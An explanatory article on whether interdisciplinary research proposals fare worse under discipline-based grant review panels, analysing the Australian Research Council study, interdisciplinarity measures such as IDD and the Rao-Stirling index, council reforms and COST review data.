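# Interdisciplinary research proposals and their success under discipline-based review panels

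## What counts as an interdisciplinary proposal and how panels judge grants

Funders such as national research councils award much public research money through competitive grants. Researchers submit proposals, other researchers review them, and the funder pays for those rated highest. Funders usually organise reviewing by field, so that chemists judge chemistry and historians judge history. Interdisciplinary proposals, which combine two or more fields, do not fit neatly into this system, and the people who write them have long complained that they are at a disadvantage. Their complaint raises two separate questions, whether such proposals are funded less often and, if they are, whether the reviewing is to blame.

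The complaint is relevant to AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. This research draws on machine learning, philosophy, economics and the study of governance, so a proposal that combines several of these fields has no obvious single panel of peers.

### Disciplines and their combinations

A discipline is, roughly, a body of specialised knowledge together with the community that teaches it and judges new work in it. No definition is universally accepted, as the US National Science Foundation's *Report to the National Science Board* (2017) acknowledges. The boundaries between disciplines also change, and an area that straddles two disciplines when it emerges may later count as a discipline of its own.

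The National Science Board's *Measuring Cross-Disciplinarity Using Publication Output* (2021) defines the two main ways to combine disciplines. Multidisciplinary research "juxtaposes two or more disciplines focused on a question" without changing the existing structure of knowledge. Interdisciplinary research differs by integrating the disciplines' data, methods, concepts or theories.

Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* describes a study of heroin prescription that drew on demography, philosophy and economics. Suppose a government wants to know whether doctors should prescribe heroin to dependent users. A demographer who estimates how many such users a city has is doing research within one discipline. If an economist adds a cost estimate and a philosopher adds an essay on the ethics, and the three reports are simply compiled, the project is multidisciplinary.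 It becomes interdisciplinary when the parts change each other. For example, the demographer uses the philosopher's argument about who has a claim to treatment to decide which users to count, and the economist uses that count to estimate costs.

A reference list can show that an author cites philosophers, but not whether the philosophy contributed to the research. More generally, Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018) point out in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output* that methods based on publication data cannot distinguish multidisciplinary from interdisciplinary research. Studies that count fields or citations therefore group the two together, regardless of which term appears in their titles.

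### From submission to the funding line

*Review of peer review* (2023), commissioned by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, describes a process that most funders roughly follow. After an applicant submits a proposal, staff check that it is eligible and complete. Two or three outside experts then write reviews, a panel ranks the applications, and the funder's leadership gives final approval. Some funders skip the outside reviews, and some add an interview.

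The European Research Council (ERC), the leading competitive funder of basic research in Europe, is a useful example because Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, analysed all 37,073 applications the ERC received from 2019 to 2023. Whether a proposal crosses fields could matter at each of the stages below.

Every ERC application goes to one of 27 panels. The choice of panel determines which proposals it competes with and which field's standards apply. A philosophy panel will judge a project that is half economics and half philosophy as a philosophy project, and the economics half will seem out of place.

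A funder can often find several reviewers who understand all of a narrow proposal, but each reviewer of a wide one may understand only part of it. Bammer also worries that reviewers from single disciplines may be poorly equipped to judge the integration of different fields, which is nobody's own specialty. Another problem is cognitive particularism, the tendency of reviewers to favour work that resembles their own in topic, method or school of thought. *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals* (Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues, 2024) cites it as one source of prejudice against interdisciplinary proposals.

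**Written scores.** About four ERC panel members read a short version of each proposal and score it alone, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. If reviewers from two fields disagree sharply, the proposal gets a middling average, which rarely wins funding. One strong supporter is often not enough. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) from a Swiss National Science Foundation call had at least one reviewer whose vote lay above the funding boundary. The sample included proposals of all kinds, but the pattern should worry applicants whose project only one reviewer fully understands.

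**Discussion.** When the panel then meets, its discussion changes few outcomes. In a large set of panels that Wang cites, discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. A panel that lacks knowledge of a topic can use an ad hoc reviewer, an outside expert who sends a written review and does not attend. Schölvinck and colleagues doubt that this works, citing three earlier studies in which such reviews had little demonstrable effect on the panel's result. However, *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas* describes outside reviewers' judgements as generally in line with funding decisions, and Wang cites an analysis of 280 applications in which the average outside score predicted the board's decision fairly well. This agreement is weak evidence of influence, because the panel and the outside reviewers may have noticed the same strengths.

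**Ranking and the funding line.** At the ERC, 32% of proposals pass the first round. In the second, panel members read a longer version, outside referees send reports, and the applicant has a 30-minute interview. The panel recommends 63% of these finalists for funding, but the budget covers only 44% of the finalists. The panel therefore ranks the proposals it has recommended, and the ERC funds them from the top down to the funding line, where the money runs out. Nearly a third of the recommended proposals fall below this line, and about 14% of all applications end above it.

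Luck plays a large part in which proposals get funded. Wang summarises a 2011 Australian reanalysis by Graves and colleagues, who redrew the reviewers' scores many times to simulate the choice of different reviewers. Of 620 funded grants, 59% would have missed out in some of the draws, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won funding in every draw. An interdisciplinary applicant can therefore infer almost nothing from a single rejection about how the system treats interdisciplinary work. Because so many proposals score close to the funding cutoff, a small but consistent handicap of a fraction of a point on a five-point scale could keep many from being funded. Detecting a handicap of that size requires records of thousands of decisions.

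### Three ways to measure interdisciplinarity

With thousands of proposals, nobody can read each one and judge how well it integrates its fields. Researchers use stand-ins, of roughly three kinds.

The simplest way to identify an interdisciplinary proposal is by the applicant's own label, which may be a ticked box, the word "interdisciplinary" in the title, or submission to a special office. The Dutch research council NWO ran such an office until 2018. Labels are easy to collect, but Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, point out that researchers differ in how readily they use the word, particularly if they suspect that it affects their chances. Some funders do not ask for a label. The National Science Foundation, for example, relies instead on records of how it handled a proposal, such as whether more than one panel reviewed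 it.

A second kind of measure uses the proposal's content. Applicants to the Australian Research Council choose from 1,238 field codes and give each one a percentage. Bromham and colleagues based their measure on these codes and percentages. Where a funder has no codes, an analyst can use the words of the proposal or the works it cites.

The third kind is based on the investigators' departments, training and publications. The number of investigators is a poor measure of how interdisciplinary a proposal is, because one person can plan a project across several fields and a large team can stay within one. In the Australian data, the number of lead investigators had a correlation of only 0.09 with the spread of a proposal's field codes, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

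These measures can give contradictory results. Abramo and colleagues compared two of them on 43,667 publications by Italian academics, one based on the fields of a paper's authors and the other on the subject categories of the work it cites. Authors' fields are easy to identify in Italy because every professor there officially belongs to exactly one of 370 fields. A paper with one author can never be interdisciplinary by the first measure, yet the three papers with the most diverse references in the collection each had a single author. The top one, by a physicist writing about geometric patterns, cited work from 31 subject categories.

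On average, the two measures rose together. On an index of reference diversity that starts at 1, papers by lone authors averaged 2.95, papers by teams from one field 3.32, and papers by teams from several fields 3.86. But the two measures did not reliably match for individual papers, and this matters because funding decisions concern individual proposals.

These are published papers, not proposals, but a small Dutch study of proposals found something similar. Schölvinck and colleagues studied the 24 projects that NWO's interdisciplinary office funded in two grant schemes from 2016 to 2018. All 24 applicants had chosen that office, so all the projects had the same interdisciplinary label. The researchers scored the diversity of each applicant's past publications and of each proposal's references. The two scores had a correlation of 0.52, low enough that a specialist could have written a wide-ranging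 proposal, or an applicant with diverse publications a narrow one.

Adams, Loach and Szomszor (2016), in *Interdisciplinary Research*, ran a larger comparison for the UK research councils and reported "seriously inconsistent results" even for the same disciplines and countries. So when studies of two funders disagree about how interdisciplinary proposals fare, one possible reason is that they counted different proposals as interdisciplinary.

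### Variety, balance and disparity

Researchers who agree on what to look at, such as field codes, still have to turn a list of fields into a number. Most follow the science policy scholar Andy Stirling, who split diversity into three parts. *Variety* is how many fields a proposal has. *Balance* is how evenly the proposal divides among them. *Disparity* is how different the fields are from each other. Bromham and colleagues, for example, want a project that joins biologists and artists to score higher than one that joins biochemists and geneticists.

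A common way to combine the parts is the Rao-Stirling index,

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the proposal in field $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between fields $i$ and $j$, from 0 for identical fields to 1 for the most distant. The four proposals below are invented, with a distance of 0.2 between genetics and biochemistry and 0.9 between genetics and fine art. The balance column uses the formula of Abramo and colleagues, which gives 1 for a perfectly even split.

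| Proposal | Variety | Balance | Distance | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% genetics, 10% biochemistry | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% genetics, 50% biochemistry | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 90% genetics, 10% fine art | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 50% genetics, 50% fine art | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Counting fields would rate all four as equally interdisciplinary. The combined index separates them, but it ranks a geneticist with a small art component above an even partnership of genetics and biochemistry, which a reasonable person could dispute. The scores are also hard to interpret. When Schölvinck and colleagues showed such scores to members of a Dutch review committee, one asked what it meant for a proposal to score half as high as the top one, which scored 0.31. The Australian study used a different formula, interdisciplinary distance (IDD), which combines balance and disparity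 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Success rates, odds and bias

The success rate is the share of decided proposals that are funded. If a programme decides on 200 single-field proposals and funds 50, the success rate is 25%. The odds of success are the number of funded proposals divided by the number rejected, which in this example is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Suppose the same programme also decides on 100 interdisciplinary proposals and funds 20. Their success rate is 20% and their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, here 0.25 by 0.33, which gives 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios are common in this literature because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds. They are easy to misread. In this example, interdisciplinary proposals were 20% less likely to win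 (a success rate of 20% rather than 25%, or five percentage points lower), not 25% less likely, as the odds ratio of 0.75 might suggest. The difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of probabilities can be larger. *Statistics decrypted* gives an example in which 20 of 100 smokers and 5 of 100 non-smokers fall ill, so the smokers' risk is 4 times as high but the odds ratio is 4.75.

Even if interdisciplinary proposals succeed less often, that alone does not show bias, which would mean that reviewers treat them worse than single-field proposals of equal merit. A difference in the mix of fields can produce a large gap without any bias. Suppose a physics panel funds 30% of its proposals and a history panel funds 10%, and neither takes into account whether a proposal crosses fields. If 80 of 100 single-field proposals go to physics and 20 go to history, 26 are funded. If 20 of 100 interdisciplinary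 proposals go to physics and 80 go to history, 14 are funded.

Combining groups can reverse the direction of a difference, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* illustrates it with simplified figures based on graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women got in, yet women did better in both faculties, with 97% to men's 91% in one and 33% to 20% in the other. This happened because a larger share of women than men had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. Something similar happens with grants. James, Buelow and colleagues (2024) report in *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* that the lower funding success rates in those disciplines apply to men and women alike.

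An analyst can correct for field by comparing proposals within the same field, but merit is much harder to correct for. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that partners from different fields need time to build a shared language, that their proposals may be less focused, and that the average quality of interdisciplinary proposals may differ from that of narrower ones. The reviewers' scores in a funder's files are a measure of quality, but they come from the people whose fairness is in doubt.

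Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub controlled for proposal quality when studying a different kind of bias, favouritism towards compatriots. They compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same proposal, adjusting for how generous each reviewer generally was. In the first round, reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.164 points higher on the five-point scale. The extra scores were almost entirely at the top, which suggests favouritism rather than better knowledge of the applicant, since better knowledge ought to produce more very low scores as well as more very high ones. A similar comparison between reviewers from inside and outside a proposal's main field would be far better evidence about bias than any success rate.

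Reviewers could be biased against interdisciplinary proposals even if these succeed as often as others. Researchers who expect a penalty may submit only their strongest interdisciplinary ideas, which should win more often than average under fair review.

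## The Australian Research Council study

Before 2016, most studies of how interdisciplinary proposals fare used only lists of funded projects or small samples of applications. Bromham and colleagues obtained anonymised records from the Australian Research Council of all 18,476 proposals submitted to its Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including those that were rejected. The more evenly a proposal spread across distant fields, the less likely it was to win a grant. A proposal at the top of their scale of interdisciplinarity had about a 15% chance, compared with about 20% for a proposal in a single field.

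The programme suits the question well because it funds fundamental research across the arts, humanities and sciences through one national competition a year. During the study it received about 3,500 proposals a year and funded between 15% and 20% of them. Its main scheme, Discovery Projects, is the Council's largest, with 15,035 projects since 2001 according to the Australian Research Council (2022). Medical research and research with industry partners mostly go through other schemes, so the results may not hold for either.

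### From lake fish to fields of research

The 1,238 field codes that applicants choose from form a tree. Its 22 broad divisions split into groups, which split into fields. For instance, phylogeny and comparative analysis is one of 12 fields in the evolutionary biology group, which is one of nine groups in the biological sciences division. Biologists use the same kind of tree to show how species are related, and Bromham and her co-authors borrowed a measure that ecologists had designed for such trees.

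The measure comes from Helmus, Bland and colleagues (2007), in *Phylogenetic Measures of Biodiversity*, who wanted to know whether a lake's fish are varied or mostly close relatives. It is based on a hypothetical trait that has no effect on survival and drifts at random as species evolve. Two species that split recently will have similar values of the trait because they share most of their history, while two that split at the root of the tree have drifted separately all along. The expected variation in the trait among a lake's fish is therefore a measure of diversity. It is larger when the species are distant relatives and when no single species dominates. Helmus and colleagues divide it by the expected variation in a hypothetical lake with the same number of species, all unrelated and equally common. The result, which they call phylogenetic species evenness, cannot exceed 1.

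Interdisciplinary distance (IDD) is the same calculation with fields in place of species and percentages in place of fish. For a proposal with $n$ fields,

$$\mathrm{IDD} = \frac{1-\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,p_j\,c_{ij}}{1-\frac{1}{n}},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the proposal in field $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the part of the path from the root of the tree to the tips that fields $i$ and $j$ have in common. A field shares its whole path with itself, so $c_{ii}$ is 1. Two fields that separate at the root share nothing, so their $c_{ij}$ is 0.

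The double sum is the average overlap between the fields of two randomly drawn pieces of the proposal. One minus this sum is the average distance between their fields, which is the Rao-Stirling index with $1-c_{ij}$ as the distance. The denominator is the highest value this index can reach with $n$ fields. For two fields, the denominator is one half, so IDD is twice the Rao-Stirling index.

If a proposal divides evenly between two fields that share no branch, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The numerator and denominator are then both 0.5, so the score is 1. If the split is 80/20, the sum is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the numerator is 0.32, and the score is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64.

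Related fields score lower, by an amount that depends on the branch lengths. For species, these lengths can be based on evolutionary time, but research fields have no such measure. Helmus and colleagues accept arbitrary lengths between taxonomic levels where nothing better is available. If, for example, the division, the group and the field each made up a third of the path, an even split between genetics and evolutionary biology, two groups in the same division, would score 0.67, and an even split between two fields within genetics would score 0.33. Other lengths would change these middle scores, but not the scores for fields that share no branch.

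The formula gives zero divided by zero for a proposal with a single field. *Phylogenetic Species Diversity Metrics*, part of the documentation for picante, a software package for such calculations, allows analysts to assign a zero here but warns that they should explain carefully what they conclude from it. Bromham and colleagues sensibly scored single-code proposals as 0, but this also puts any wide-ranging project whose author entered only one code at the bottom of the scale.

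IDD also gives odd results when a proposal adds a small component from another field. If a proposal is split evenly between two unrelated fields and a third unrelated field is added at 10%, taking 5% from each of the others, its score falls from 1 to 0.88, whereas its Rao-Stirling index would rise from 0.50 to 0.59. IDD falls because it compares the proposal with an even three-way split. Most people would say that the third field made the project slightly more interdisciplinary, so IDD is an uncertain guide to individual proposals with one or two minor components, though this matters less over thousands of proposals.

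### How large the gap is

Bromham and colleagues recorded each proposal as 1 if the Council's process recommended it for funding and 0 if not. They then fitted a generalized linear mixed model. This is logistic regression with an added allowance for groups in the data. Here the groups were years, so a lean year could have a lower base rate without distorting the estimate for IDD. The fitted line for the log odds, or logit, was

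$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success}) = -1.355 - 0.403 \times \mathrm{IDD}.$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the right-hand side gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. For a single-field proposal, the odds are $e^{-1.355}$, or 0.258, and the probability is 0.258/1.258, or 20.5%. The table shows the same calculation for several invented proposals, using the equal branch lengths assumed above.

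| Proposal | IDD | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 0 | 20.5% |
| Two fields in the same group, 50/50 | 0.33 | 18.4% |
| Two fields with no shared branch, 80/20 | 0.64 | 16.6% |
| Two groups in the same division, 50/50 | 0.67 | 16.5% |
| Three fields with no shared branch, 45/45/10 | 0.88 | 15.3% |
| Two fields with no shared branch, 50/50 | 1 | 14.7% |

The odds ratio for the most interdisciplinary proposals compared with single-field ones is $e^{-0.403}$, or 0.67. The chance of success falls by 5.8 percentage points from the bottom of the scale to the top, a relative drop of 28%. For a funder, this means about 58 fewer grants per 1,000 proposals at the top of the scale than per 1,000 at the bottom. The change is less dramatic for an applicant, since a single-field proposal already fails about 80% of the time and the most interdisciplinary one fails about 85% of the time.

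The estimate is fairly precise. The slope is 6.8 standard errors from zero, so a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 0.60 to 0.75. If the success rate for single-field proposals is taken as exact, the rate at the top of the scale is roughly 13% to 16%. A gap this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹), but the P value doesn't show what caused it.

### Other explanations that the authors checked

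The slope persisted when Bromham and colleagues took the number of codes into account. This makes it less likely that the slope appeared simply because applicants listed too many codes and reviewers disliked the lack of focus. They also tried one measure based only on the number of codes and another based only on how evenly the percentages were spread. From these they concluded that both balance and disparity affected success, so they combined the two in IDD.

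Team size does not seem to explain the lower success of interdisciplinary proposals either. Projects across fields might need more people, and large teams might look unwieldy, but proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better (slope 0.03, P = 0.003). The effect is so small that it would take about 13 extra investigators to offset the difference between an IDD of 0 and an IDD of 1. Reviewers do not seem to have objected to collaboration itself. Similarly, projects with international collaborators are 11% more likely to win Discovery funding, according to the Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026).

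Differences between universities could also have produced the gap. The leading research-intensive universities win funding for a larger share of their applications, so if their staff submitted narrower proposals, interdisciplinary work would look less successful only because more of it came from other universities. Bromham and colleagues found almost no difference in IDD between groups of universities, which explained 0.1% of its variation. Including the type of institution in the model changed the slope only from −0.40 to −0.39.

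The researchers also searched titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary" and "cross-disciplinary". Proposals with these words had higher IDD scores and lower success rates. The search does not depend on the tree or the percentages, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the IDD formula. However, the search was less sensitive than IDD.

### Results by field

The division of a proposal's main code also matters, because some divisions fund a larger share of their proposals than others. Bromham and colleagues found that success fell as proposals became more interdisciplinary in nearly all 22 divisions, so averaging the success rates of a proposal's component fields cannot be the main explanation. If it were, researchers in fields with high success rates would lose by adding a partner from another field, but those in fields with low rates would gain, and success would rise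 with interdisciplinarity in some divisions.

In mathematics, the reference division, the slope was −0.68, which roughly halves the odds of funding between the bottom and the top of the scale. The chart of all 22 divisions is easy to misread because its vertical axis is labelled as a change in the proportion of proposals funded, but the values are differences in log odds, according to the caption. A value of −0.5 therefore means a fall from a 20% success rate to about 13%, for example, rather than a fall of 50 percentage points.

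The chart gives separate estimates for computing, philosophy, economics and law, the fields closest to AI alignment research, but each estimate should carry little weight on its own. The overall slope has a standard error of 0.059, based on 18,476 proposals. An average division has about 840 proposals, so its standard error would be nearer 0.28, assuming that IDD varies as much within the division as it does overall. If such a division had a slope of exactly −0.40, its 95% interval would run from −0.95 to 0.14, which includes both no penalty and a penalty more than twice the average.

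There is also little sign that the penalty differs between fields. Bromham and colleagues found that adding IDD to the model, with a separate slope for each division, improved its predictions (chi-squared of 57.9 for 22 slopes). But a single common slope can account for most of this improvement, since it is 6.8 standard errors from zero, and the square of 6.8 is about 46. The other 21 slopes add only about 12, less than the 21 or so expected by chance. This comparison is rough because the two models do not control for exactly the same things. Even so, the best guess of the penalty for an interdisciplinary proposal based in computing or philosophy is the overall slope, not the point on the chart for that division.

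### How the Council assigned proposals to panels

Outside assessors wrote reports on each proposal for the Council. Under the funding rules that the Australian Research Council (2014) issued as the study period ended, a standing body called the College of Experts then had to "moderate external assessments and recommend fundable Proposals". So College members, rather than the outside assessors, made the recommendations that Bromham and colleagues analysed.

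Records of more recent rounds describe how College members divide the work. For grants starting in 2024, 98 of them sat on five discipline panels and considered 2,592 applications with the help of 8,406 outside reports, about three per application, according to the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Projects Selection Report for funding commencing in 2024*. An applicant's field codes normally determine the panel. ResBench's *FoR to ARC Discipline Panel Lookup*, an online tool in which applicants can enter their codes and see where they lead, lists five panels:

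- biological sciences and biotechnology
- engineering, information and computing sciences
- humanities and creative arts
- mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences
- social, behavioural and economic sciences

The Council's executive directors check the sorting and can move an application to another panel. They can also assign a cross-disciplinary application to College members from more than one panel. An alignment proposal that combined computing, economics and philosophy would have codes belonging to three of the five panels.

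These panels are broad. Philosophy and law belong to different divisions of the classification but go to the same panel, as do mathematics and chemistry. A project that was half philosophy and half law could have a high IDD and still face a single panel with members from both fields. A project that combined philosophy and economics might have no higher an IDD but cross a panel boundary. If the panels of 2010–2014 were similarly broad, IDD is only loosely related to the problem people usually blame, which is a panel without the right expertise.

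Bromham and colleagues did not separate these cases. Their model had a variable for a proposal's main field but none for the panel that reviewed it or for whether members of several panels had taken part. All the proposals also went through the same general system of discipline-based panels, so the study cannot show whether a different kind of panel would have narrowed the gap. A useful test would compare proposals with equal IDD scores, some that stayed within one panel and others that crossed between two. If panel boundaries cause the gap, the proposals that crossed them should do worse.

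### Quality, codes and repeat attempts

The largest gap in the data is the quality of the proposals. The model included no reviewers' scores, no measure of the applicants' track records, and no later results from the funded projects. Bammer (2016) points out in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?* that the result could reflect either unfair review or weaker proposals. Bromham and colleagues left the cause open, prefacing their conclusion with "Whatever the cause of the correlation". Their university was less careful, describing interdisciplinary research as "consistently short changed" in its press release, *Despite advantages, cross-discipline research has a lower chance of receiving funding* (2016), which implies that the research deserved more. In the same release, Bromham said the next step was to find out why interdisciplinary research was less likely to be funded.

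Applicants choose their own codes and know that the codes influence who will review them, so the percentages may partly reflect tactics. An experienced applicant with a project in computing and philosophy might enter only computing codes to reach a sympathetic panel, while a novice might list every field the project touches. If that happens often, high IDD scores will be more common among people who are worse at applying for grants, and the penalty will look larger than it is. The check on institutions only partly corrects for this, since both kinds of applicant work at every university.

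Careless coding would have the opposite effect. If applicants guess at their percentages, IDD becomes a noisy measure of how interdisciplinary a project is. Random noise in a variable usually flattens its slope, so the true penalty would be steeper than −0.40. Researchers can't tell from the codes alone which effect is stronger, but they could find out by having independent readers code a sample of the proposals and comparing the results with the applicants' percentages.

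Repeat applications are a smaller concern. More than four in five proposals failed, so many researchers probably applied again in a later year, and the model has no variable linking proposals from the same person. The 18,476 proposals may therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent proposals would. The main result probably still holds, because the slope would be more than three standard errors from zero even if the true standard error were twice the reported one.

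Early praise for the study was less independent than it looked. In Williams's article, *Interdisciplinary Research Attracts Less Funding*, the systems biologist Luís Amaral called the study the first rigorous confirmation of a long-held suspicion, and the ecologist Matthew Helmus commented on the appeal of cross-disciplinary work. Neither man took part in the research, but the paper thanks both as peer reviewers. Helmus was also the lead author of the biodiversity measure on which IDD is based.

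### The Council's response

The Council responded to the finding in October 2016, about three months after the paper came out, with a *Statement of Support for Interdisciplinary Research* (2016). The Council's chief executive at the time, Aidan Byrne, had given feedback on the paper before publication. The Council undertook to ask applicants whether and how their project was interdisciplinary, and to use the answers and the field codes when choosing reviewers. Interdisciplinary proposals would go to College members with experience of such work or, failing that, broad expertise. The outside assessors would either have the right combination of expertise or come from different disciplines. The Council also planned to analyse success rates "from time to time".

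The next year, Senator Kim Carr asked in writing what had changed. In its reply, published as the Senate Education and Employment Committee's *Interdisciplinary projects*, the Council said it had added the question to the application form and now recruited some College members and assessors for their interdisciplinary expertise. It also reported that proposals that applicants identified as interdisciplinary had a success rate of 18.5% across all its schemes in 2017, against 18.7% for all proposals, which seems to show that the problem had gone.

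The comparison slightly understates the gap, because "all proposals" includes the interdisciplinary ones. According to the reply, applicants also described 59% of the funded projects as interdisciplinary. These three numbers imply that the remaining proposals succeeded about 19.0% of the time, so the gap was about half a percentage point rather than 0.2.

Half a point is still small, but it is consistent with the earlier study. A label that covers 59% of funded projects must include many that are only slightly interdisciplinary. The Council's definition allows this, since it covers any team of researchers from different disciplines and anyone who applies one discipline's methods to another's problem. The fitted line from 2010–2014 predicts a half-point gap, near the average success rate, between two groups whose IDD scores differ by less than 0.1. The 2017 figures could therefore mean that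 the Council had solved the problem, or that the box on the form separated proposals that hardly differed. They also combine schemes with different success rates, which can hide a gap or create one. Success rates by IDD score within Discovery Projects, before and after the changes, would have been much more informative.

Years later, some researchers still considered the question open. NITRO-Oceania, a network for interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary research, urged a government review of the Council to recommend a working group to examine the success rates of interdisciplinary proposals and the experiences of applicants. The Council's statement of support has changed little. The 2024 version keeps the same approach to choosing reviewers and adds that the Council will convene selection panels with interdisciplinary members "as required".

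### Reforms since 2024

Changes to the grants system may matter more than the statement. For grants starting in 2025, the Council split the Discovery Projects competition into two stages. Applicants first submit an expression of interest with the project's basic design. Members of the College of Experts assess it under guidelines from the Australian Research Council (2024), and only applicants who do well may submit a full application. In the first round, 1,141 of 4,147 expressions of interest (27.5%) went through, according to Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council introduced stage before full applications to reduce wasted effort*. Unsuccessful applicants received a letter ranking but no written comments.

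The short first stage lets interdisciplinary applicants propose an unusual combination of fields with less work. But College members now reject almost three-quarters of proposals on the basis of a brief outline, which has little room to explain why two distant fields belong together. A project whose strength only a specialist would recognise may never reach the full application stage. Applicants who get a rejection letter without comments also cannot tell whether the mix of fields was the problem.

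A larger reform followed in July 2026, when the Council published the final report of its review of the whole grants program. The Council will replace 15 schemes with seven, starting in 2027. The main scheme, Breakthrough, will support excellent projects of any type in any discipline, with about 700 grants a round. A smaller scheme, Explore, will fund riskier work on new theories and ideas, with about 150 grants a round and 5% of the money. Explore will open first, in March 2027, according to the Australian Research Council's *Release of the National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report*. The Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program* page lists one more round of Discovery Projects, scheduled for early 2027.

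Explore could suit some interdisciplinary projects, since a new combination of fields is often risky. However, many interdisciplinary projects are not especially risky, and a proposal within one field can be very risky. The Australian Research Council mentions encouraging interdisciplinary approaches as one opportunity of the review, but none of its recommended actions addresses how reviewers should judge such approaches.

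The effect on interdisciplinary proposals will depend mostly on the new review process, which the Council has not yet designed. During consultations, the Council heard that its current process may be too conservative for highly novel or exploratory research. It plans to use more international assessors with diverse expertise and to consider trialling new review methods, possibly with some use of AI. It also intends to improve its data so that it can evaluate each scheme. Its records already include field codes, panels, outside assessors' reports and, since the 2016 study, applicants' own answers about whether their work is interdisciplinary. The Council could use these records to repeat the analysis on newer proposals and check whether the gap is wider for those that cross panel boundaries.

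## Success rates at other funders

Records from funders that review proposals differently can help show whether discipline-based panels caused the gap that Bromham and colleagues found in Australia. At COST, a European programme that does not sort applicants by discipline, interdisciplinary proposals scored about as well as others. In the UK, researchers with grants from more than one research council later won more and larger grants than similar colleagues. The UK finding is compatible with the Australian one because it concerns careers rather than individual proposals, but the COST finding is harder to reconcile with the Australian result.

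### Scores at COST

COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for research networks. Researchers from at least seven countries apply together. A successful network receives about €600,000 over four years for meetings, training schools and exchange visits, according to COST's *Proposers’ Guidelines* (2026). Its members have to fund the research itself from other sources.

Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, analysed 1,928 proposals from five calls between March 2015 and September 2017, with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. A proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity had a "negligible and not significant" effect on its scores, across scientific fields and whatever the reviewers' own expertise. The team also found no evidence of "turf wars", in which reviewers defend their discipline against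 outsiders. Seeber's short article for general readers, *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, adds that the team tried several measures of interdisciplinarity and controlled for several other predictors of the scores.

The COST study would probably have detected a handicap as large as the Australian one, so its null result is informative. Its sample is about a tenth the size of the Australian one, but scores carry more information than yes-or-no decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, an average score just over 0.2 standard deviations lower would produce the Australian fall in success rates. If interdisciplinarity also varied as widely as in Australia, the standard error of the estimate from 1,928 proposals would be about 0.07, and a handicap of that size would be about three standard errors from zero.

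That calculation assumes an accurate measure of interdisciplinarity, but COST's records are cruder than the Australian ones because applicants choose up to five research areas without giving percentages. A network that is 90% medicine and 10% law can therefore look the same as one that is half medicine and half law, although their IDD scores would be 0.36 and 1. If half of the variation in the measure were noise of this kind, the expected effect would shrink to about 0.1 standard deviations and could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

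*Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, by Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, uses the same five calls and measures how widely each proposal's research areas were spread over six broad fields, such as natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. At least half of the proposals had all their areas in one field. At least a quarter were spread at least as widely as a proposal with two areas in one field and one in another. COST therefore received many proposals that spanned more than one of these fields, but the measure counts a project in physics and chemistry as work in a single field.

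Equal average scores would not guarantee equal success rates, because COST funds only the highest-scoring proposals. In those five calls it funded 166 of 1,939, or 8.5%. Suppose that interdisciplinary proposals had the same average score as others but that their scores varied 10% less, perhaps because reviewers who understood only part of a proposal avoided the highest marks. About 6.4% of them would then reach a funding cutoff that 8.5% of the others reached, a relative drop of a quarter, which is close to the Australian figure. Seeber concludes that interdisciplinary proposals had similar chances of funding, but he infers this from their scores. With only 166 awards, a direct comparison of success rates would be too imprecise to confirm it.

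### What "panel-free" meant

Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo attribute the result to what they call a panel-free system. The term is confusing because COST had bodies called Review Panels throughout the study period and for more than eight years afterwards.

Seeber and colleagues describe COST's procedure in their study of disagreement. Applicants did not choose a panel. An algorithm suggested reviewers whose expertise matched the research areas the applicants had selected. COST staff then made the final choice, checking for conflicts of interest and making sure that the reviewers covered all or most of those areas. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately, without knowing who had written it, and then tried to agree on a joint report and final score. All proposals competed in a single pool, and COST funded those with the highest scores.

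The Review Panels started work after the reviewers had finished. COST's *Open Call for Proposals* (2015) required them to check the quality of the evaluations, settle disagreements and rank the proposals that had passed the threshold. Under rules issued a few months after the last call in the study, COST set up new panels after each deadline according to the number and topics of the proposals (COST, 2018). Some panels clearly leaned towards one discipline. Wullaert (2020), a biomedical researcher, lists two panels on which he served in 2018 and 2019, both on biomedical networks.

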